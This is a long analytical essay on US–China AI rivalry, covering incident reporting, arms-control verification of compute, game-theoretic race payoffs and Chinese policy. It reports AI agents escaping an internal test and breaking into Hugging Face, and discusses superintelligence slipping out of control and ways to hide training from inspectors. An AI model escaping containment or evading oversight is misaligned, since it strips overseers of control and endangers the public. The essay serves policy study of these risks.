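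The United States would also benefit from this notice in a different way than in the example with the 2% chance, where a country benefits because its rival has fewer accidents. Here the accident has already happened and was America's own fault, so Washington would send the notice to avoid retaliation and in the hope that Beijing would do the same one day. These are good reasons, but they depend more on Beijing's later behaviour.

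In the real case, some help crossed the border without any government arranging it. The Business Times' *随着美国在人工智能领域加大赌注，中国能否凭借开放权重模型赢得世界？* reports that safety restrictions on closed models stopped Hugging Face from examining the malicious code, so it ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own servers. An article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao works, treats this as evidence for international cooperation and credits the Chinese model with helping to contain the incident. By The Business Times' account, the model did forensic work, which is useful but different from stopping an attack. But GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators because it would work with malicious code, which would also make it useful to an attacker.

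### A duty to report at home

Sharing safety knowledge depends on companies reporting their accidents. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A government without such a system can pass on only what companies choose to reveal, and a company that has just lost control of its AI agents has reasons to delay disclosing it.

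The Chinese rules that Zhao describes could leave some escapes unreported. China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. The Hugging Face agents escaped during an internal test, so it isn't clear that these rules would require a Chinese laboratory to report a similar escape. Framework 3.0 covers escapes from test environments, but it is only guidance. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the doubts about the American proposal for an alert system.

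The threshold for reporting an incident matters as much as the duty to report it. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly meets Triolo's test of unauthorised access, but it may not meet Chan's test of serious physical or economic harm. A high threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies but miss many early warnings that laboratories could learn from. A low threshold might send officials in both capitals so many notices that they stopped reading them carefully.

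### What each side would have to check

Sharing safety knowledge needs less verification than a limit on AI development, such as the slowdown that Sacks thought nobody could check, because a side gains less by cheating. If the United States sends China a method for containing agents and Chinese engineers ignore it, the United States loses only whatever strategic advantage it gave up by sharing the method.

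Incident reports are harder to check. A government could falsely describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident with an AI agent. Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the victim may see the same traffic in both cases. If the report included addresses, times and copies of the malicious code, the victim could compare them with its own records. It could then establish what the agents did, but not whether anyone had told them to do it.

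As the dates in July suggest, an honest report can arrive too late to be useful. Selective reporting is probably the most likely failure. A government could report accidents that the press has already found and leave out any that involve its army or an unreleased model. The other government would receive regular, accurate reports and might conclude that nothing worse had happened. It could discover the unreported accidents only by spying or by waiting for the damage to show.

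Some visibility into the other side's safety practices may still be better than none. Sheehan, quoted in the Jewish World Review column, expects leaders without it to "assume the worst" and believe that the other side is neglecting safety to win. An incomplete exchange could correct some of that pessimism, provided that neither government assumes there were no accidents just because none were reported.

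Even complete and honest sharing would leave much of the pressure to hurry in place. If Chinese test methods cut the safety work of the American developer in the earlier example from three months to two, it would keep three months of its five-month lead instead of two. It would lose less of its lead by being careful, unless it used the extra month to take on something riskier, but a rival that skipped the work would still gain on it.

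## The case for replacing the race with joint work and agreed limits

People who want to replace the race think the pressure to hurry matters more than anything safety researchers could share, because a developer may know how to make a system safe and still not take the time to do it. They want the United States and China to agree on what neither will build yet, and some also want them to do part of the development together.

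The argument is mostly about *superintelligence*, which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines as an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" much more broadly, to mean AI in general.

### How a race for superintelligence could defeat itself

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended racing for artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman respond to advocates of such a race for superintelligence. Without estimating how likely superintelligence is, they take two assumptions that the case for racing needs and ask what else follows from them. One assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome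 even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

If both are true, China would see an American project near completion as a threat to its existence. It could steal the results, which would end the American lead, or it could attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see three ways Washington might avoid this, and none helps. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that needs so much electricity, construction and staff is hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time to be careful.

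*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The same assumptions make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The case for racing therefore assumes that capability will jump, for example because AI systems do the research on their successors. A jump would leave engineers the least time to develop new ways of controlling the system. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

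This is a good reply to Bessent, who said there would be no day after tomorrow if China won, but not to someone who wants a lead for more ordinary reasons, such as economic growth or better network defences. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Even if they persuaded everyone, the competition over chips, exports and most AI products could continue.

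The risk of a pre-emptive attack is the least certain part of the argument. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting, but players in a game don't face the losses of a real war. The argument also depends on China's leaders believing that superintelligence would be decisive. If they see AI mainly as a tool for economic growth, they have little reason to attack or to sign a treaty.

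### When holding back pays

Whether these dangers are enough to prevent a race depends on what each government expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone brings only 2 because the winner still risks war, loss of control and a coup. (Their table makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first, which is not the usual order.)

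A government that expects its rival to hold back should then hold back too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. A country that holds back gets 10*p* on average, and one that races gets 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%, so on these numbers the two governments need very little trust in each other.

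The result depends heavily on the score of 0 for the country that falls behind, which is barely worse than the 1 for a race. That is odd, because the argument starts from the assumption that the loser would be at its enemy's mercy. If the 0 is changed to −80, holding back is the better choice only when *p* is above 91%. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race might end in war or extinction, so it should also score very low. If a race also scores −80, holding back is better at any *p* above zero. The disagreement therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose the race than to take part in it, which nobody can measure.

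Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Four proposals

The most ambitious proposal is a joint laboratory, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. Each country would know what the laboratory was doing because its own scientists would work there. But the laboratory would be one more competitor unless its members closed their rival projects, and each side would teach the other much of what it knows about building advanced AI. The laboratory would also do little about the concentration of power that worries Katzke and Futerman, since whoever ran it would control the most powerful system in the world.

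A treaty could instead forbid both countries from building superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while people kept access to today's safe applications. The ban also covers research that would make the agreement harder to verify, so the treaty would have to suppress some knowledge as well as limit computing. A method for training powerful models on a few ordinary computers would presumably be banned, because inspectors could no longer find the training by looking for large data centres. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023),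 borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, asks for much less. More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies urged Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories want governments to be able to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports.

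Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because a more capable version of the swarm that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt common standards and speed limits, followed by an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

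Amodei wants to slow the race without ending it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China and measures against unauthorised distillation.

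| Proposal | What would stop | What the two countries would do together | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | Rival projects, if the members agreed to close them | Build the most advanced systems | Each country's staff inside the laboratory, and inspectors elsewhere |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Lead a coalition that enforces the limits | The parties, using several methods of verification |
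| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Help develop tools for slowing down | Nobody yet, because the tools come first |
| Amodei's plan | Unchecked speed, but not training itself | Coordinate on safety as far as possible | Outside evaluators inside companies; checking China's compliance remains a challenge |

Advocates of limits disagree about what should happen after a breach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, think the prospect of renewed racing and war may deter both sides without such a threat. It is hard to imagine either country bombing the other's data centres over a disputed training run. A more believable response would be for members of a joint laboratory to withdraw their staff and money. Under Amodei's plan the United States would still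 have its chip controls, but they can't do much to deter a breach if China faces them even when it complies.

Keeping the chip controls is also the part of his plan that Beijing would find hardest to accept. A Chinese official could reasonably see the plan as a request to slow down while remaining behind. But Anthropic has argued that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power, a version of the argument from the lead.

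### What inspectors could count

Since inspectors can't read every researcher's mind or notebook, most proposals for verification start with the equipment.

The most powerful models need very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments could register these chips when they leave the factory and track them to their buyers. They could then use satellite images of large construction sites to look for the data centres that house the chips. They could also compare each site's electricity use with the number of chips its owner has declared. A site that draws far more power than its declared chips need may contain undeclared ones.

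Inspectors can use the number of chips at a site to work out the largest training run it could complete. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. In 100 days the site could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the treaty's ceiling were 10²⁷, no single run of that length could exceed it. If the ceiling were 10²⁶, the site could exceed it within a month, and inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

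That is much harder, because a company can use the same chips to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need trustworthy records from the chips or people inside the company, because they couldn't learn enough from the models alone. In a science brief on verification, the United Nations (2025) called computing power one of the most promising things to check, but found that current techniques don't let outsiders reliably verify the inner workings of frontier models.

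Better algorithms are almost impossible to detect from outside. If a new training method halves the computing power needed, a company can use half the ceiling to train a model that once required all of it. After three such improvements, it needs only an eighth. Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would have to know about the improvements, and developers have strong reason to keep them secret. A country could also split a run between many small sites or hide a large one underground.

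Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder. They are still optimistic about checking a superintelligence project because they expect it to need the largest data centres and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The second expectation looks less likely to hold now than when they wrote. If superintelligence comes from AI systems that improve their successors, as Amodei fears, the dangerous work may happen inside companies that sell ordinary AI products, on the same chips.

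Inspections can also endanger the inspected country, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that it is complying may also see things that help to attack or overtake it. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off between transparency and security from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. It is worst for technologies that are used throughout a country and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail, and recommend a treaty on superintelligence alone.

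Some of the methods needed for verification exist. Governments have satellites, companies have auditors, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, though a company inviting evaluators in at home is very different from a Chinese laboratory admitting Americans. The tools for verifying agreements between governments that distrust each other are less advanced. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still lists verification among the technologies that the US government should help to develop. The full report from the Institute for Progress also recommends using the official talks with China to prepare verification measures, which could make verification a subject for joint research.

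Fist and colleagues don't want a slowdown yet and aren't certain that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, they would want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, proposes slowing down first and using the time to build checks against covert development. Sacks, who said that the United States could neither trust nor verify, would be unlikely to accept a slowdown before those checks exist. Both governments would have to give up so little in the first slowdown that they would risk it without good checks.

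Agreed limits need checking far more than shared research does, because a country that keeps to a limit is exposed if the other cheats. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and expects a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman use these numbers to show why a government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. But if inspections cut the 20% to 5%, waiting would be safer.

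### Cheating while the other side waits

Skeptics of agreed limits can argue that a country gains most from a secret breach when everyone else complies, so a treaty would favor the government most willing to lie. In an open race, a country that speeds up may gain a few months on a competitor that is also hurrying. If the competitor has stopped, even a slow secret project will finish first.

Katzke and Futerman reply that this treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, a country that cheats gets a payoff of 2 instead of 10, because it still has to control what it builds, prevent power from being concentrated among a few people, and avoid an attack if the other country finds out. The only reason to cheat would be fear that the other country was already cheating, so verification has to keep that fear low but doesn't have to catch every breach.

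The reply works only if leaders believe that a secret victory would be worth so little. Suppose they value it at 12, and a breach that the other side discovers returns both countries to a race, worth 1 to each. Both are now tempted to cheat, and honesty is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 18%. If a secret victory is worth 30, the chance has to be above 69%. A president whose engineers say they can control the system may well value a secret victory at 30, and he could be wrong to trust them.

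Progress in safety research could make secret projects more attractive, because a country that can better control advanced systems takes less risk by building one alone. The same progress would make it safer for the two countries to lift the limit together, so an agreement would need a procedure for lifting the limit as well as for enforcing it.

The other side also has to discover a breach in time to respond. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a new data centre on the necessary scale would be visible long before it produced superintelligence. But they also assume that the decisive jump would be very fast, and a country could make it with a new algorithm in a data centre that inspectors had already approved. The other side might then learn of the breach too late.

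### What the two governments said

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. When American technology leaders called for a slowdown soon afterward, the reactions of the American and Chinese governments showed how far off that political will was.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his first essay, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also said "we can put guardrails", but gave no details. The next day he posted that the only guardrails AI needed were a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT",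 according to WBOI's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On a call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that day, he called fears about AI a "hoax", Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports.

Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He is right that a company can pause without permission, since OpenAI had paused its model training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company that pauses alone may only fall behind its competitors, so the people calling for a slowdown want government help.

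News reports differ on what Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes "any form of globalist regulation". "Globalist" would leave room for American laws and perhaps for a deal with Xi alone, but "robust" would rule out much more. A day later he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi, so he presumably thinks guardrails need not slow anyone down.

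Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that the question also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened US national security, so Guo was probably angry partly about that. He rejected the campaign for a slowdown but did not say whether China would accept a limit that bound both countries equally.

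Guo was more forthcoming the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, which is hard to reconcile with a coalition run by Washington and Beijing, and harder still with a plan that starts among democracies.

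Some advocates expect an accident to change these answers. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) begins a scenario for a verified slowdown after a "warning shot". The break-in at Hugging Face persuaded Amodei, but two months later Trump was calling such fears a hoax.

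## Whether a state can be treated as a single actor in a race

Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs to two players, the United States and China, either of which can decide to hold back. People who take the fourth view doubt that such players exist. A national leader, several ministries, an army and a handful of rival companies all want different things, and their separate choices make up what outsiders call American or Chinese AI policy. If so, an agreement between the two leaders to end the race could stop very little.

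A *unitary actor* is a state treated as one decision-maker with one consistent set of goals. Many people who doubt that the United States and China can be treated this way also doubt that the two countries are pursuing the same goal, but these are separate objections. China might be unitary and want better factories, with no interest in superintelligence. It might also be divided and still race for superintelligence because three of its companies wanted it. Most of the writers who reject the word "race" dispute that the countries share a goal, and they often still treat each country as a single actor.

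### Why treat a state as one actor?

Few scholars who treat states as single actors believe this is literally true. Kenneth Waltz defended the assumption in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) as a simplification that explains a lot. States have no government above them, he argued, so each has to look after its own survival. A state that ignores a rival's successful methods puts itself in danger, so states copy each other, and governments with different politics end up behaving alike. For example, after Prussia defeated France in 1871, other European armies copied the Prussian general staff.

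Something similar happened with AI this year. When Anthropic released Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. Z.ai said in August that it had matched Mythos. One could predict that response without knowing which Chinese officials argued for what. But Waltz meant his theory to explain broad patterns over time, and it is little help in predicting whether Beijing will buy a particular chip this year.

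James Fearon used the same assumption to ask why rational states would fight, since war destroys things that both could have kept. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each of them 20. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both would prefer any division that leaves each of them more than 30. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon showed how they might still fail to agree. Each knows its own strength better than the other does and has reason to bluff. A promise may also be worthless if the balance of power is about to shift. If one state's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year, the other could expect only 10 − 20 = −10 from fighting then and would have to accept almost any terms, so it may prefer to fight now for its 30.

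Katzke and Futerman fear the same kind of pre-emptive attack, prompted by a coming jump in AI instead of a growing army. Fearon didn't claim that domestic factions have no effect, but he deliberately left domestic politics out to see whether war could happen without foolish leaders or warlike factions. It can, so removing every hawk and lobbyist from Washington and Beijing would not remove the danger.

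A government that feels threatened can also make its country act more like a single actor. The US government took over the railways during the First World War. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court made him give them back. Xi has more room to act. In February, at a technology park near Beijing, he told business leaders and officials to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major projects, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, so the US government would have far more to take over, and courts could block it.

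### Three explanations of one decision about chips

In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. The Chinese government limited imports and made companies seek approval for their purchases, even though a country that far behind in a race ought to buy every chip it can get. As of spring 2026, remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Nvidia had not sold any H200s in China, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

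Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 three times, each time with a different model of how governments act.

In the *rational actor* model, a government compares its options and picks the one that best serves its goals. Under this model, Beijing would have weighed faster progress now against dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off, and chosen independence. That is consistent with Kyle Chan's explanation that Beijing wanted to favour its own chipmakers. But the opposite decision would have fit the model just as well, as an attempt by China to catch up.

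In the *organisational process* model, large organisations do what their routines equip them to do. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites in the pattern they used at home and did little to hide them. No strategist in Moscow would have chosen this, because it helped American analysts recognise the sites in photographs. Chinese officials who have spent years helping industries replace imports, and have procedures for it, might have handled the H200 as one more import, without anyone deciding how many months of AI progress to give up for a stronger chip industry.

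In the *governmental politics* model, people with different jobs bargain over a decision, and the result may be something none of them would have chosen alone. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes on Cuba and others preferred diplomacy, and their argument led to the naval blockade. In China, AI laboratories presumably want Nvidia's chips, domestic chipmakers want the laboratories as customers, and security officials distrust American hardware. Case-by-case approval gives each group some of what it wants.

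The Chinese government doesn't publish its deliberations, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and more than one may be. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. A rational actor would start buying chips if it came to believe a few months' delay could be decisive. An organisation would keep rationing them until someone changed its procedures. A government of bargaining factions would change course when one group gained influence, even if nothing had happened abroad.

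Stephen Krasner objected to Allison's third model in 1972 on the grounds that a president chooses his advisers and decides whom to listen to, so bargaining among them matters less when he cares about the outcome. Both Xi and Trump care about AI, so treating each country as one actor may be accurate enough for the few questions they settle themselves, such as whether to have an incident channel at all. It is less reliable for the many decisions that neither man follows closely, which include most of those involved in carrying out an agreement.

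### One race or several?

Chan's claim that China is running several AI races rests on examples of products and policies. Alibaba's method of *quantisation*, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely, can halve the memory a model needs without making it perform worse, according to Brookings. In adoption, more of the new models uploaded to Hugging Face are now built on Chinese models than on American ones, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In physical products, Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding to cities worldwide, and the government is pushing AI into factories, schools and hospitals through its "AI Plus" programme.

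These examples show where Chinese firms are doing well, but not what they want most. A laboratory that most wanted general intelligence but could not get enough chips would also work on efficiency. Chan grants that the shortage of computing power is part of the explanation, so some of the difference between the two countries could disappear if China had more chips.

Kahl divides the contest into advanced models, computing infrastructure, worldwide influence over technology and standards, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots and weapons. He expects neither country to win in every area. The United States may keep its lead in the most advanced services while China spreads slightly weaker, cheaper models and puts AI into machines, a result he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity. His figures on computing power support the American part of this forecast better than the Chinese part. Kahl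 still treats each country as a single actor, so his argument challenges the idea of a race with one overall winner but has little bearing on factions within each country.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race. Militaries will keep accumulating AI capabilities, with no point at which one side has won. Companies also lose their leads. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked and so knew where to focus. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

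Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down. But knowledge about AI models spreads through papers, paid access and researchers who change jobs.

The hardest case for Arbel and Tokson is AI that improves itself, because a small lead might then grow. Suppose two countries start six months apart. If each country's capability doubles every three months, the leader always has four times as much as the follower. If each country instead adds one unit a month, the leader is still six units ahead after five years, but that is a lead of only 60 to 54. Arbel and Tokson expect something closer to the second pattern, because limited electricity and hardware, along with diminishing returns, would slow progress.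 That is plausible but unproven, and it is the most important assumption in their argument. They think a country could make a temporary lead permanent only by using it to disable its rival, and a rival that believed in the first pattern would worry about that.

Graylin, who spent 35 years working on technology businesses in China, argues against treating a state as a single actor. He says Chinese laboratories compete with each other to survive and earn their money in different ways. MiniMax gets about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, while Z.ai gets more than 60% from systems that businesses run on their own premises. The companies also have different commercial reasons for giving models away, though the practice can look like a national strategy. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. He adds that before January 2025, neither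 government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved.

This is better evidence against treating China as a single actor than anything in Chan or Kahl. But Graylin thinks the state can still direct these firms when it sees a critical national interest, and he mentions that it recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. In his advice, he also treats each country as a single actor, describing the United States and China as two hunters who must decide whether to cooperate. This simplification is hard to avoid for long when writing about policy.

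### How firms used the China argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links Washington's belief in a single race to American companies' use of fear of China since 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its evidence is mostly public testimony, advertisements and lobbying documents. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one on copyright.

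According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim about China as a sales pitch.

The dispute over chips is the clearest example of how rivalry with China can lead to nearly opposite American policies, depending on who is in office. Anthropic says the United States needs strict export controls to beat China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The Biden administration's policy was closer to Anthropic's position, and several of its officials thought the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage. Some of Trump's advisers reject the idea that such intelligence is near, and they define victory as a world that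 runs on American technology.

The change of policy fits the views the new team already held at least as well as it fits the news from China. Transformer describes the team's ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. A unitary actor responding to new facts could also explain the change, since DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office and a rational government might have concluded that the controls weren't working.

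The companies may still be right about China, since an argument can be true even when it benefits the person making it. Transformer accepts that some of the people involved sincerely believe the argument. It also discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the research organisations that the story names as influences on Biden's chip controls.

Edelman, the former Obama official, thinks Americans often use the race to justify policies after the fact, but he doesn't see it as purely an American invention. He said on the Brookings podcast that in China it is "more baked into the dynamic".

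### Why there may be a race anyway

Companies can race even if their governments do not. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. A laboratory that cuts its testing short for fear of a rival is just as dangerous when that rival is American, so critics of the idea that the two states are racing offer less reassurance than they seem to. If they are right, Washington would need to restrain its own companies.

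Belief in a race can also create one, as Arbel and Tokson point out, although this fits awkwardly with their title. Each government sees the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent and spends more, and after a few rounds the threat is real. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that moving too slowly with military AI is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. Edelman wonders whether American restrictions strengthened economic nationalists in Beijing and won support for a domestic chip industry that would otherwise have looked too expensive, though he admits that nobody may ever know.

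The American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", came out in July 2025 during an international AI conference in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but it shows how a slogan written for Americans can weaken the Chinese officials and researchers whom Washington would most want to deal with.

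Better information may not be enough to undo such a belief. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She argues that they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat a few striking examples as representative. If she is right, a new measurement showing China further behind would not make anyone feel safe enough to slow down.

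Even if China prefers adopting AI to building general intelligence, the two countries may still compete, because adoption also brings power. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including those to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than a year to approve a model for sensitive work, and he cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a model 20 months old. An army that takes a year to approve a model gains little from a lead of four to seven months. A Chinese army with weaker models but quicker approval could have better AI in use, which would give American generals good reason to hurry.

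*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, treats the United States and China as competing in a single race rather than many. It calls their contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" because the best models, the most computing power and the best researchers decide it. It treats all other countries as being in a different competition. The results so far don't look like a contest with one winner, since the United States and China each lead in something. That could change if AI began to improve itself quickly.

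### How China's aims changed in 2026

In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* called the claim that the two countries were racing towards it "misleading". Official documents mostly supported this view. Transformer found no mention of general intelligence in the AI Plus plan, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. Chinese planners compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also had not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to build general intelligence would need. On the podcast in June, Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders believed in AI but not in artificial general intelligence.

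The same month, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were already trying to close the gap with Anthropic in AI that improves itself. According to Mint, Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years on such systems, in an effort called the "Touch High Project". He also promised billions of dollars for understanding how AI makes its decisions. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November he was calling self-improvement a critical path to general intelligence.

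The government's language became stronger too, although much of it expresses worry. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a national safety framework warned in 2024 that AI might one day copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The *Qiushi* article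 doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

A government that fears an intelligence explosion must think one is possible, which makes it harder to say that Beijing sees AI as just another kind of electricity. That doesn't mean Beijing wants to cause one. The blogger jacquesthibs now has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This goes a step further than Chan's phrase from five months earlier, but they are different observers, and Chan was speaking mainly about the government.

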